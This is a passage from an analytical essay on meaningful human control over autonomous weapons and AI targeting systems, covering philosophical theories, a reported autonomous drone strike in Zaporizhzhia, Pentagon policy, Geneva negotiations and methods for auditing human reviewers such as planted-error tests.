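An override relies on someone to catch an error at the last moment, while control in advance tries to prevent the error, for instance by limiting where and when a weapon may search. The fullest philosophical account of control in advance is *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018). It builds on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility, which holds that a person is responsible for an action if it comes from a decision-making process that responds to reasons and is the person's own. The paper extends that process to include machines and derives two necessary conditions for meaningful human control.

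Their "tracking" condition requires the whole arrangement of people and machines to respond to the relevant facts and to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. They borrow the idea from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who held that a person knows something only if she would not have believed it had it been false. Suppose a commander uses a sensor to find out whether children are at a target. The sensor must report children if they are there and report none if they are not, across a reasonable range of situations and not just on one occasion. An image classifier that told wolves from huskies failed in this way. It gave good results, but it was detecting the snow that appeared behind most of the wolves, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

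Tracking resembles the working test for substantive control, since both depend on what would have happened if the facts had been different. But tracking does not require anyone to decide at the time of the attack. The weapon itself may respond to the different facts, as long as it does so in the way the relevant people would want.

The "tracing" condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand both what it can do and what effects it may have, and also that others may justly hold her responsible. The condition fails if programmers know the system's limits but think its use is the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the system, because nobody then has both kinds of understanding. Tracing is meant to prevent harm as well as to assign blame afterwards, because a person with both kinds of understanding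 is in a position to stop a bad deployment.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven do not think a human must approve each attack shortly before it happens. They also doubt Mark Roorda's suggestion that following NATO's existing targeting procedures is enough. A commander may be formally required to judge whether civilians are present, whether an enemy could tamper with the software and whether her staff could switch the weapon off in time, yet lack the training to judge any of these well.

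Wood (2026) goes further and defends some weapons that nobody can supervise or recall after launch. He points out that requiring direct human control over every attack would rule out missile defences that armed forces already use. He also rejects tracking as a requirement, since people control their thermostats even though the devices have no information about why they want a warm room. In his view, competent users must be able to foresee roughly what a system will do and narrow the range of possible results.

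His main example is an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, sound and ground vibration. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers. Its users can keep it away from farmland and building sites, launch it at night when farmers are at home, or set it to shut down after an hour. They can also add a camera or require several sensors to agree. Requiring agreement helps less when the sensors share a weakness. If each of three sensors mistook one bulldozer in ten for a tank, independently of the others, all three would be wrong about one in a thousand. But bulldozers are large, loud and heavy, so if one sensor mistakes a bulldozer for a tank, the others probably will too.

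Wood contrasts "will-extending" systems, which carry out what a person has decided, with "will-offloading" systems, to which people hand over the decision. A commander who sends the anti-tank weapon to destroy every armoured vehicle in one map square has made the decision herself. An analyst who approves names because the software is usually right has handed over the decision, even though he presses the button. Wood therefore thinks that decision support can threaten human control more than some autonomous weapons do, though he accepts that good design and training can prevent this. On his distinction, having a person in the loop does little to show that human control is substantive.

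Wood's idea of control is weaker than substantive control because it does not require control over results. He says that someone who fires a gun blindly into the air still controls the gun but is using it with gross negligence. Perhaps so, but the shooter does not control whom the bullets hit. Likewise, a commander who knows that her weapon may confuse a bulldozer with a tank controls the decision to run that risk, but not the result if a bulldozer appears. Wood would reply, correctly, that nobody fully controls results in war, so an assessor has to judge how much of the result the commander left to chance.

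Wood also assumes that users act in good faith and know their weapons, and he excludes systems that keep learning in the field. His argument depends heavily on these assumptions.

Hepworth and colleagues propose replacing "meaningful human control" with "meaningful human command", because they consider control too close to micromanagement as machines become more capable. People would direct machines more as they direct units, setting the purpose and limits but leaving the method open. This could spare commanders from supervising every movement of a large group of drones. But a stated purpose doesn't cover every situation, and a good subordinate handles the rest by understanding what the commander would want. Until machines can do that reliably, commanders will mostly need to set narrower limits for them than for people to command them well.

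### New conditions and new versions

Control in advance depends on knowing how a system will behave, and testing is the main way to find out. A weapon that makes no mistakes in 300 independent trials could still have an error rate of about 1 per cent, because a weapon with that rate would pass all 300 about one time in twenty (0.99^300 ≈ 0.05). This figure applies only to conditions like those of the trials. Trials in dry summer fields do not establish the error rate in snow, or against an enemy who parks tanks beside tractors.

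Just Security's *Embedded Human Judgment in the Age of Autonomous Weapons* acknowledges that testing cannot predict every outcome, especially against an enemy who adapts. It describes control as shared among designers, commanders and operators, and suggests that operators may have the least. Commanders should therefore learn how a system is likely to fail and take this into account when they plan. They can respond to an untested condition by testing, narrowing the mission or leaving the weapon behind.

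An update can make the commander's limits out of date even if nothing on the battlefield changes. She set them for the version whose weaknesses she knew. If the new version handles bulldozers better but confuses ambulances with troop carriers, her rule about farmland is out of date and she has none about hospitals. Wood excludes weapons that learn in the field, and an update made without the commander's knowledge poses much the same problem. Just Security makes commanders responsible for overseeing updates and calls for a new legal review when a system has changed substantially. But a small change to the code can change behaviour a great deal. A sensible rule would treat every update as a new weapon until someone has repeated the relevant tests, and would let commanders refuse it in the meantime. The delay is a disadvantage when the enemy is adapting quickly.

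### The strike at Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026 a small Russian drone flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, crashed into a wall and exploded, killing three civilians. One was Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student who was running away. Kramer (2026), in *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*, reports that human operators had programmed the drone to go to the station. Its software then chose the exact object to hit, most likely propane tanks.

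The account rests on Ukrainian officials, drone experts and the forensic team that examined the wreckage. They found Nvidia minicomputers and no antennas on drones from this attack and others in the city. The data was not encrypted, so investigators could see stored images of the terrain and code for the kinds of object the drones were to recognise. Nvidia confirmed that photographs of two recovered drones showed its Jetson Orin module, which identifies the hardware but not what the software did on 6 July. Ruberry (2026) notes in *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* that Nvidia does not sell the module in Russia, though buyers can find it on resale markets. Russia had not publicly confirmed the account, according to Outlook India (2026). Kateryna Bondar of the Center for Strategic and International Studies told Kramer that it would be the first documented case of a Russian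 drone with such a system killing civilians.

If the account is right, nobody could have called the drone off when people came into view, because it had no antenna to receive an order. But a radio link might not have saved them. Local air-defence officials say Russia has been aiming its autonomous drones at petrol pumps and propane tanks, which suggests the people who launched this one were willing to endanger anyone nearby.

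The attackers chose a petrol station in a city, the type of object to strike and when to launch, although the use of software to select the target can make it look as though nobody chose to attack civilians. Had they chosen differently, the students and drivers there would have been safe, so they had substantive control over whether to attack the station. They had no control over who would be standing beside it when the drone arrived. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven discuss a similar case, in which a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack. Both their conditions for human control are met, because the weapon serves her reasons and she understands what she is doing. They use their theory to establish who is answerable for such an attack, and they are clear that human control does not make it right. Wood assumes good faith, so his defence does not cover the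 strike if the attackers were aiming at civilian objects.

The software may also have worked badly. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that developers had trained the drone in virtual reality to track specific objects. A street in Zaporizhzhia differs from a simulation, and the drone hit a wall. The limit on where it could search kept it close to one station. If the drone had been sent with the same software to find propane tanks anywhere in the city, the people who launched it would have had far less control over the result.

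### When an override is enough, and when it is unnecessary

Monitoring and an override can be enough for an opaque system if reviewers can check each recommendation against outside evidence before anyone fires, and if a refusal stops the strike. A target list of fixed buildings could meet this standard if an analyst compared each building with a recent image and had the authority to remove it from the list. Monitoring in Feaver's sense should include the strikes that reviewers approved, because otherwise the errors they missed will not be counted.

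An override is not enough if the reviewer has no information except the system's output, or if decisions come faster than she can check them. It also does not protect people when the system leaves something out. She can reject a name on a list, but if the software does not warn her that a building is a school, she may see no reason to intervene. More staff and better sources could fix some of these problems. Where they cannot, as with weapons that must react in seconds or have lost their radio link, people can only exercise control in advance, and commanders should not use the weapon if that control is inadequate.

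A human supervisor with a veto is unnecessary when limits set in advance already determine the outcomes that matter. A ship's missile defence on an empty stretch of sea is the clearest case. Its targets are objects, its crew can know that no civilians are near, and tests can cover most of what it will meet. During an attack, a sailor with ten seconds and the same radar picture would add little. Ukraine's newer interceptor drones are an intermediate case, because a person still makes the choice that requires judgement. Outlook India reports that an operator selects the incoming drone and gives the command to engage it, and the interceptor can do the rest.

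The ship's crew still needs a way to switch the system off between attacks, and the captain needs to know when conditions have changed. Once the ship is under an airline route, the sea may be just as empty, but an object on the radar could now be a passenger jet. A veto would not solve this problem if the crew had no independent way to identify the object. The captain would have to decide before any aircraft appeared whether to leave the system on.

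## Do current rules require substantive control?

The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023, requires developers to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy depends on people using that judgement, as a captain must when deciding whether to leave a missile defence on near an airline route. American diplomats defend the directive's wording abroad, where many governments want a stricter rule.

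### What the Pentagon's directive requires

The duty applies to the design of the weapon, so a weapon complies if it lets its operators use judgement, even if their unit gives them neither the time nor the information to do so. The directive also sets no minimum amount of judgement. According to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026), American officials leave this open on purpose, because the right amount varies with the mission, the system and even the function within a single weapon. For example, a counter-drone defence under heavy attack may need less human input than a loitering munition (a drone that circles until it finds a target) over a city.

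Other parts of the directive are more specific. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request the operator's input. Trained operators must be able to understand its interface, and the Pentagon must test the weapon under realistic conditions and review its legality. The limits on time and area are a form of control in advance. They would rule out an anti-tank weapon that kept searching beyond the one-hour limit its commander had set, but they do not help her judge whether an hour was too long.

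According to the Lieber Institute article, the directive requires that people be able to understand, intervene in and override a system when necessary. The text requires less, because it does not ban weapons that nobody can recall after launch.

Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before the armed forces receive it. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, with the research chief in the first and the acquisition chief in the second. Weapons that attack only targets an operator has selected are exempt. Operator-supervised weapons that defend a crewed ship or a base against sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, which would cover the captain's missile defence. The deputy secretary of defence can waive the senior review, but not the legal review, in cases of urgent military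 need. A waiver removes one of the few points where someone outside the programme would ask whether commanders can really use their judgement.

None of this applies to the software that gives the officer in the targeting cell her names, because the directive covers only weapons and a program that ranks telephone records is not one. The directive does cover the missile, but as a semi-autonomous weapon, because it strikes only targets that an operator has selected. The officer selects a target by pressing a button, and the Pentagon would class the missile the same way whether she had eight seconds or half an hour to decide. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), by a US Army lawyer, describes a regulatory gap around the use of AI to develop targets.

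The defence secretary can rewrite the directive without a vote in Congress, which requires only that the Pentagon report changes within 30 days. The debate was still about the 2023 version in July 2026, when Tan (2026) argued in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* that the Pentagon should update its definitions because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means.

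### The dispute over the word "control"

American diplomats repeatedly raise three objections to making "meaningful human control" a legal standard. The first is that the law of armed conflict already requires human judgement where it matters, since attackers must distinguish fighters from civilians, weigh civilian harm against military gain and take precautions. The second is that a fixed standard would handicap armed forces whose enemies ignored it. The third is that commanders, operators and the people who design and approve weapons already bear responsibility. In March 2026 the American delegation in Geneva rejected the term "human control" and proposed "good faith human judgement and care" instead.

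In the same session more than 70 states supported a binding standard of meaningful, or context-appropriate, human control, from a weapon's design to its use. One argument for this standard is that users will probably not know who or what an autonomous weapon will strike, or when and where, as the International Committee of the Red Cross warned in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026). A commander who doesn't know these things cannot weigh the harm to civilians, so a general duty to weigh it may bind her even though she cannot comply. According to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026), the UN human rights office has also questioned whether machines can make such assessments, and warned that armed groups and criminals could obtain weapons that target people.

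The Americans are right that existing law requires more than a human's presence. Under Article 57 of the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, people who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. The United States has not ratified the protocol but accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. An officer with eight seconds can verify almost nothing. Her commander might argue that nothing more was feasible at that pace, but he set the pace, and the duty also applies to people who plan attacks. But a court or investigator would have to decide after the strike whether the duty was met, case by case and often without access to the records.

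"Good faith" would make the American standard easier to meet. An officer who sincerely believes that the system is right acts in good faith when she approves its list, even if she has no way to notice an error. The test concerns her state of mind rather than what she could find out and change, which is what substantive control depends on.

| Wording | Who uses it | Does it rule out approving a strike in eight seconds with only a name and a score? |
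|---|---|---|
| "Appropriate levels of human judgment" | Directive 3000.09 | Only if Pentagon officials consider that level inappropriate |
| "Good faith human judgement and care" | American delegation, March 2026 | Probably not, if the officer trusts the system honestly |
| "Context-appropriate human judgement and control" | Drafts in Geneva | Depends on who judges the context |
| "Meaningful human control" | Many states seeking a treaty | Yes, if it includes adequate information, as Article 36 proposed |

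The Lieber Institute article adds that a rigid standard could force operators to run every weapon by hand. Some versions might do that, but a standard would not if it counted control that operators exercise in advance, as Article 36 did for the sensor-fused shell.

DiNapoli goes further than his government. He thinks the Pentagon already applies meaningful human control in a disjointed form and should openly adopt it as its standard for AI in targeting. He wants it to replace talk of a human "in the loop", because that phrase doesn't specify how much the human must contribute and its meaning depends on where one draws the loop. He gives the example of a driver using adaptive cruise control, who is in the loop if the process includes steering and switching the system on, but only on the loop if the process is keeping a safe distance from the car ahead.

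His argument weakens the claim that the standard is foreign to American practice, but the United States could still have reasons to resist it in a treaty. A government can follow a standard at home, where its own lawyers interpret it, but refuse to let other governments or foreign courts decide what it means.

The European Union's AI Act sets more specific duties for civilian AI. It requires developers of high-risk systems to enable human overseers to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. But the act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes.

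### How the Pentagon applies its own principles

The Pentagon's AI principles do cover decision-support software. The department adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020, and a 2021 memorandum set out six "tenets" of responsible AI, which encourage oversight, verification and real-time monitoring. A Senate committee asked Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), to review how the department was carrying them out. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published on 14 October 2026, counts 378 uses of AI that the department had reported by February.

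GAO surveyed ten officials about ten of these projects, some of which identify targets automatically. Most had taken at least initial steps to follow the tenets, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*. Six said their teams had identified risks in using the system in operations. Four said their project's requirements did not align with the tenets, and three did not know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

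The figure of six is the hardest to interpret, since a team may find risks simply because it looked for them. The four misaligned projects are more worrying because requirements tell a developer what to build, although some of the projects were at an early stage. The three officials' lack of knowledge about monitoring bears most directly on control. If nobody monitors a targeting system after deployment, commanders may keep relying on it after the enemy changes its habits. Ten officials' accounts of their own projects cannot show how common these problems are across the other 368.

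The Responsible AI Division, which is supposed to help such teams, had filled three of its ten authorised posts by February 2026, and officials told GAO that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a reorganisation. Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026) reports that 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete in April. A council that shares advice between the services did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025, and officials in four parts of the department said they had problems in that period that closer cooperation might have eased. The Pentagon agreed to define the council's role and address the staff shortage, but it had done neither by 22 October, only eight days after the report came out.

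Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, pointed out that the tenets are a memo, not a department instruction, so a project can depart from them without breaking a binding rule. The Pentagon's leaders have also put speed first. Hegseth said in January 2026 that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the impacts of imperfect alignment". The AI strategy he issued that month calls for responsible AI to use models free from suppliers' limits on lawful military uses, although those limits are one outside check on the military.

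The binding directive has a similar weakness because it relies on realistic testing. In a separate review, GAO found that the Pentagon's operational test office had cut many civilian posts after an order from Hegseth in May 2025, including those of staff who assess individual weapons programmes. GAO warned that the office would struggle to oversee testing effectively if the shortage continued.

### What governments agreed in Geneva

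The expert group on autonomous weapons adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Its members agreed on elements of a possible instrument but not on whether it should be binding. Drafts of those elements called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and a later version called for "control and human judgment". Neither phrase specifies how much a person must know about a target or how long she must have to consider it. Because the group works by consensus, the September text had to be acceptable even to governments that had rejected a fixed standard in March. The governments' agreement is therefore little evidence that they share a view of how much control is enough.

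Meanwhile support for negotiations had grown quickly. The women's peace organisation WILPF counted more than 40 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft when the March session began and more than 70 when it ended. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts the number at 76 by September, including 70 members of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published during the November review conference, gives a higher count, but it covers support for a binding instrument, not for that particular draft. In October 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee had backed a call to negotiate an instrument. But the convention's members also decide by consensus, so a large majority cannot start treaty talks if a few military powers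 object.

At the review conference, which ended early on 21 November, seven countries, including Brazil, Austria and New Zealand, proposed negotiating a binding agreement, according to NetNewsLedger's *UN-backed talks extend autonomous weapons discussions without binding rules* (2026). The United States and Russia opposed binding rules. Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports, citing Swiss broadcasting, that some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate" and that the conference settled on "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, used the word "elaborate". The expert group now has two years to draw up an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol.

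Nakamitsu called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible, although the UN secretary-general had wanted one by the end of 2026. According to Anews, the Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity. It wants a ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that target people, with restrictions on the rest. Stop Killer Robots, which wants a similar treaty, complained of a "watered-down mandate". Human Rights Watch said the agreement did not set out the steps needed to adopt new rules.

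For now the mandate places no new duty on anyone who uses a weapon. The wording the experts produce by 2028 may matter as much as its legal force. A binding treaty that only repeated "context-appropriate" would let each government decide what its own context requires. A voluntary text that listed what a reviewer must know before approving a strike would be easier to break without penalty, but it would give parliaments and auditors specific criteria to check.

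### What Washington and Beijing announced

While the diplomats were meeting in Geneva, Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that AI makes. AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", he added, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and ensure that it always remains under human control, but the account does not mention military decisions. As of 20 November, the American government had not published its own summary of the meeting, according to The Straits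 Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*.

Udinmwen (2026) points out in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained which actions count as major, how involved a person must be, or who would check compliance. Sky News Arabia reports that officials have mentioned no written agreement.

Bessent's descriptions of the understanding also differ in scope. One covered any military decision by AI, another covered only major actions, and a third required a human only when someone launches a major operation. American forces met the third condition in the war with Iran, since people ordered the campaign. By Admiral Cooper's account, people also kept final authority over each target. The understanding would therefore have allowed the strike on the school in Minab.

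Promises of human control can be clearer when they cover only nuclear decisions, because there are few such decisions and few people can make them. In November 2024, Xi and President Joe Biden affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. A White House framework from that year, which DiNapoli quotes, barred agencies from using AI to remove the human "in the loop" from actions critical to the president's nuclear decisions. But these promises still mainly require a human to be present, so a president with six minutes to decide and only a single computer's warning to go on would satisfy them.

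### How practice can lower the standard

If no rule defines how much control is enough, armed forces may decide this through what they build and use. In *Emerging Norms around Military Applications of AI*, Bode (2025) distinguishes written norms, such as treaties, from social norms, which are often unwritten understandings of what is appropriate. International initiatives on military AI widely endorse human control or oversight but leave its required quality unclear. Bode argues that decades of practice have filled this gap and unintentionally made a reduced form of control seem acceptable.

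Bode's oldest example is air defence, which 89 states operate. From the 1960s, designers automated more and more of it because missiles arrived too fast for people to handle. Operators became supervisors with little to do until they suddenly had seconds to decide, often without understanding how the system had classified an aircraft. She links these difficulties to the shooting down of three airliners between 1988 and 2020 and to two friendly-fire incidents in Iraq in 2003.

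Loitering munitions extend the problem over larger areas and longer periods. The anti-personnel models that Bode and a colleague examined can fly for 15 minutes to six hours and have ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres. A munition with a 50-kilometre range could in principle strike anywhere in an area of about 7,850 square kilometres (π × 50²), unlike a shell that searches one small, fixed area. Most manufacturers say a human is in or on the loop, but many of the weapons seem able to attack without human approval.

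The Turkish Kargu-2 drone shows how hard this is to check. In 2021 a UN panel reported that forces affiliated with Libya's government had used it in 2020 to attack militias without human supervision. The maker, STM, replied that an operator carries out every mission, although it had earlier advertised both autonomous and manual modes. If a weapon has both modes, inspecting its hardware reveals little about which one its users chose.

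Decision-support systems, her third case, affect earlier stages of targeting, where software influences what people consider as well as what they approve. A preference for action over inaction can add to automation bias.

Standards can fall this way without anyone choosing a low one. Suppose a reviewer has eight minutes for each target, and each new system halves that time. Officials compare each system only with the one before it and find the change tolerable. After six new systems, she has 7.5 seconds. A word like "appropriate" in Directive 3000.09 does little to prevent this, because officials may reasonably interpret it by looking at what armed forces already do.

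Widespread use does not prove that governments approve of the result, however. The Defense Science Board responded to the Patriot shootings by recommending a larger role for operators, so practice can also lead people to raise a standard. Practice alone does not easily change the law. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, what states do counts in interpreting a treaty when it establishes their agreement about its meaning, but dozens of governments are publicly demanding stricter control. Bode's argument is stronger as an account of what officers and officials come to see as normal.

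She also judges control mainly by what operators can do when they use a system, so she gives little weight to control exercised beforehand. This matters least for loitering munitions, given their range and endurance.

Bode wants governments to state each person's role in the process, such as correcting errors, stopping the system in an emergency, slowing decisions down or bearing responsibility. If the officer in the targeting cell had a written duty to catch wrong names, an auditor could ask why her superiors had given her eight seconds and no evidence.

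## How can an assessor judge a particular system?

When an officer has eight seconds to review a name and sees no evidence, other people have decided how fast the names arrive and what her screen shows. The procedure below therefore covers those people as well as the officer. It combines the questions political scientists ask about armies with findings about operators from experiments and wartime cases. Nobody has validated it, which would mean checking that two assessors working separately give similar grades and that systems with poor grades strike more wrong targets.

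### Three questions about six decisions

Assessors should first specify the system, place and period, for example the targeting software that one headquarters used between March and June. They then examine the six decisions about a military AI system: buying it for a mission, defining targets and tolerable error, choosing data and versions, setting the supplier's conditions, releasing each weapon, and investigating failures. For each decision, they ask who made it, what those people could know at the time, and whether they ever decided otherwise and what happened when they did.

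For each decision, the assessor should identify the person or office that made it, and the date. If a supplier's engineer chose a cut-off of 80 and nobody in the ministry looked at it, the assessor should not record that the ministry set the cut-off. When judging what people could have known, the assessor should count only evidence they could reach in the time they had.

Assessors need to ask whether the people overseeing a system could have decided otherwise, because an absence of conflict can hide a lack of power, as it did in Brazil under Sarney. The best evidence is a refusal that took effect and did not harm the person who refused. If nobody has ever refused, assessors cannot tell whether people agreed or were unable to refuse. They should mark the grade "untested" until an exercise supplies some evidence.

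The grades of high, medium and low follow the rules researchers use for civilian control, plus a condition about knowledge. For a high grade, the people entitled to decide must also have the information the decision depends on. If they have only part of it, the grade is medium, and if they do not know there is anything to reverse, it is low. A supplier's friendship with the current minister does not count as a working institution.

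| Decision | Evidence for a high grade | Evidence for a low grade |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition and mission | Ministers and parliament approved this mission and have turned others down | The system moved to a new mission and nobody with authority noticed |
| Targets and tolerable error | A named commander set the cut-off after seeing the error rates | The factory setting still applies and no commander knows of it |
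| Data, tests and version | The armed forces retest every version and have rejected one | The supplier installs updates and nobody retests |
| Supplier's conditions | The conditions are in law or contract, and a tested substitute is ready | The supplier can withdraw in mid-operation and there is no substitute |
| Release of each weapon | A reviewer with independent evidence can stop a strike, or limits set in advance determine what the weapon can hit | Reviewers see only what the system shows them |
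| Investigation and withdrawal | An outside office finishes its investigations and has suspended the system before | The unit investigates itself and cannot work without the system |

Assessors should report all six grades rather than an average. A system with five high grades and a low one for investigation would average close to high, even though nobody would learn of its mistakes. The grades also show only order. The step from low to medium may not be as large as the step from medium to high, so adding the grades up has no clear meaning.

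### The evidence to demand

A policy document establishes who may decide. To find out what people did, assessors need rejection rates, the time spent on each decision, the outcomes of rejected and accepted cases, a record of every version change, the later treatment of people who refused, and a list of investigations with their completion dates.

The rejection rate is easy to collect and easy to misread. Let e be the share of the system's recommendations that are wrong, h the share of wrong ones that reviewers reject, and f the share of right ones that they reject. Then

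rejection rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Suppose one system is wrong in 1 per cent of its recommendations and its reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors, while another is wrong in 10 per cent and its reviewers catch 10 per cent of the errors. Both teams also reject 1 per cent of valid targets.

| Out of 10,000 recommendations | Accurate system, good reviewers | Weaker system, poor reviewers |
|---|---|---|
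| Wrong recommendations | 100 | 1,000 |
| Wrong ones rejected | 90 | 100 |
| Right ones rejected | 99 | 90 |
| Rejection rate | 1.9% | 1.9% |
| Wrong ones approved | 10 | 900 |

The rejection rates are the same, but the poor reviewers let through ninety times as many mistakes. A low rejection rate alone therefore does not show that reviewers are poor, because the system may be accurate.

Even civilian organisations seem to know little about how often their staff override AI. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) criticise "human in the loop" as a label that reassures people without describing what the human does. They propose surveying people who work with AI about how often they override it or defer to it, what they can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

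An army can estimate the missing quantities by following up its own cases. It should take a random sample of accepted cases, because complaints come only when someone survives and knows whom to tell. For rejected cases, it should check what later intelligence showed about the person and whether their name came up again on the next shift. Someone outside the unit should do the checking, because checkers who use the system's criteria for a militant will confirm its mistakes.

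Average review times can mislead, because a reviewer who approves nine names in twenty seconds each and spends 97 minutes on the tenth averages ten minutes per name. Assessors should ask for the full distribution of review times, especially in the busiest hours, and for logs of which files and images the reviewer opened.

Version records need to show the date of each change, who approved it and the results of any new tests. Assessors can also run the same thousand old files through the old and new versions and count how many names on the target list change. If 130 names change and nobody at headquarters knew, the update altered the target list without a decision by anyone in the chain of command.

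The treatment of people who refused is the hardest item to document. Few officers refuse, and those who did so most often may have left, so comparing promotion rates will seldom be conclusive. Private interviews, including with people who have moved to other posts, will probably reveal more. Investigations are easier to document, because a one-page list can show how many began, how many finished and what changed afterwards.

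### Planting known errors

Following up real cases takes months and misses every error that nobody discovers. Assessors can measure h faster by planting errors and counting how many the reviewers reject. Airports have done this for years. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) reported that the US aviation regulator was introducing software that showed baggage screeners fictional guns and other threats at random and recorded their responses. The principle is older than airport screening. Schwaninger and Wales quote the psychologist Donald Broadbent, who in 1964 discussed the efficiency of radar monitors and industrial inspection.

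The airport system, called threat image projection, adds the X-ray image of a weapon or bomb to the scans of 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the machine immediately shows her whether it had added the threat. If it had, she examines the scan again without the added image.

Screeners' results on planted images seem to reflect their ability to detect real threats. *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, a 2025 study by Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, analysed about 1.2 million planted images that 728 screeners at a European airport saw over four years. For 474 of the screeners, it also used the results of covert tests, in which auditors tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who caught more planted images also did better in the covert tests. Earlier evidence was weaker. A 2017 study that the 2025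 study cites found a correlation of 0.31 in one set of data and none in another.

A targeting cell could run a similar test as an exercise. The organisers need past files that investigators have since found to be valid or wrong. A file might be wrong because a building had become a school or a telephone had changed hands. The organisers restore each file to its state at the time and mix, say, 40 wrong files with 360 valid ones. The officers who normally review files then review these at their usual pace and on their usual screens, and may call the analysts they would normally call. Evidence of each error must exist somewhere. If reviewers miss an error because their posts give them no way to reach that evidence, this shows a weakness in the arrangement, not in the reviewers.

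Suppose they reject 6 of the 40 planted errors, or 15 per cent. Forty is a small number, so the assessors should report a range. One standard method, the Wilson interval, uses the observed share p, the number of cases n and z = 1.96 for 95 per cent confidence:

[p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.15 and n = 40 this gives 0.181 ± 0.110, or about 7 to 29 per cent. The test cannot distinguish reviewers who catch 7 per cent of errors from reviewers who catch 29 per cent, but it can rule out a claim that they catch half. If they had rejected 60 of 400 planted errors, the range would narrow to about 12 to 19 per cent. The method treats the cases as independent, so the true uncertainty is larger if a few tired reviewers handled most of them.

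The meaning of the 15 per cent depends on how many valid files the same officers rejected. If they rejected 54 of the 360, which is also 15 per cent, they were guessing. If they rejected only 4, they could tell good targets from bad but missed most of the bad ones. Airport systems that only add a weapon to the image of a passenger's bag record hits and misses. To count false alarms, an airport also has to show screeners whole images of harmless bags, according to Buser and colleagues.

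Before the test, the assessors should also obtain a standard to compare the result with. Suppose 10 per cent of the targets a system proposes are wrong, and reviewers reject 1 per cent of the valid ones. If the reviewers catch 15 per cent of the wrong targets, 8.7 per cent of the targets they approve will still be wrong. If the minister will tolerate at most 2 per cent, the reviewers would have to catch about 82 per cent of the wrong targets.

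A test that measures a team's performance well may be too short to judge any one member fairly. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 planted images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 per cent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners and the rest was chance. They recommend at least 0.8, and ideally more than 0.9, when a score has consequences for someone's job. Under the formula they used, a test k times as long raises a reliability of r to kr / (1 + (k − 1)r). Reaching 0.9 would therefore take roughly 390 images, while 40 would give only about 0.48. A commander who reprimanded an officer over results from 40 planted cases would be responding to chance about as much as to the officer's work.

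People also miss more threats when threats are rare. At the airport in the study, planted images appeared in 2.9 per cent of bags. An exercise with 40 errors in 400 files has a much higher error rate than a good targeting system would, so reviewers will probably catch a larger share of errors in the exercise than in real use. To plant 40 errors at the airport's rate, organisers would need almost 1,400 files. Reviewing them would take about 690 hours at half an hour each, but only about three hours at eight seconds each. The test is therefore quickest to run where reviewers spend the least time on each file, which is also where assessors have most reason to run it.

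Planted test cases are a poor measure if they look fake. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (2022) reports that 51 professional screeners rated a sample of 600 planted images and judged that 34 per cent contained visible flaws or an unrealistic scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65 per cent for loose items in trays and 8 per cent for bags. Screeners may then learn to spot the plant instead of the threat. Old targeting files used as test cases have the same weakness if a reviewer can recognise them by their dates or formatting, or remembers the case.

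Missing a planted gun in an airport test does no harm because the bag never held one, but a planted target that reviewers fail to catch on a live list has a real address, which could be attacked. Assessors should keep planted cases out of any system that can pass them to a weapon, even though this makes the exercise less realistic.

### Two invented systems

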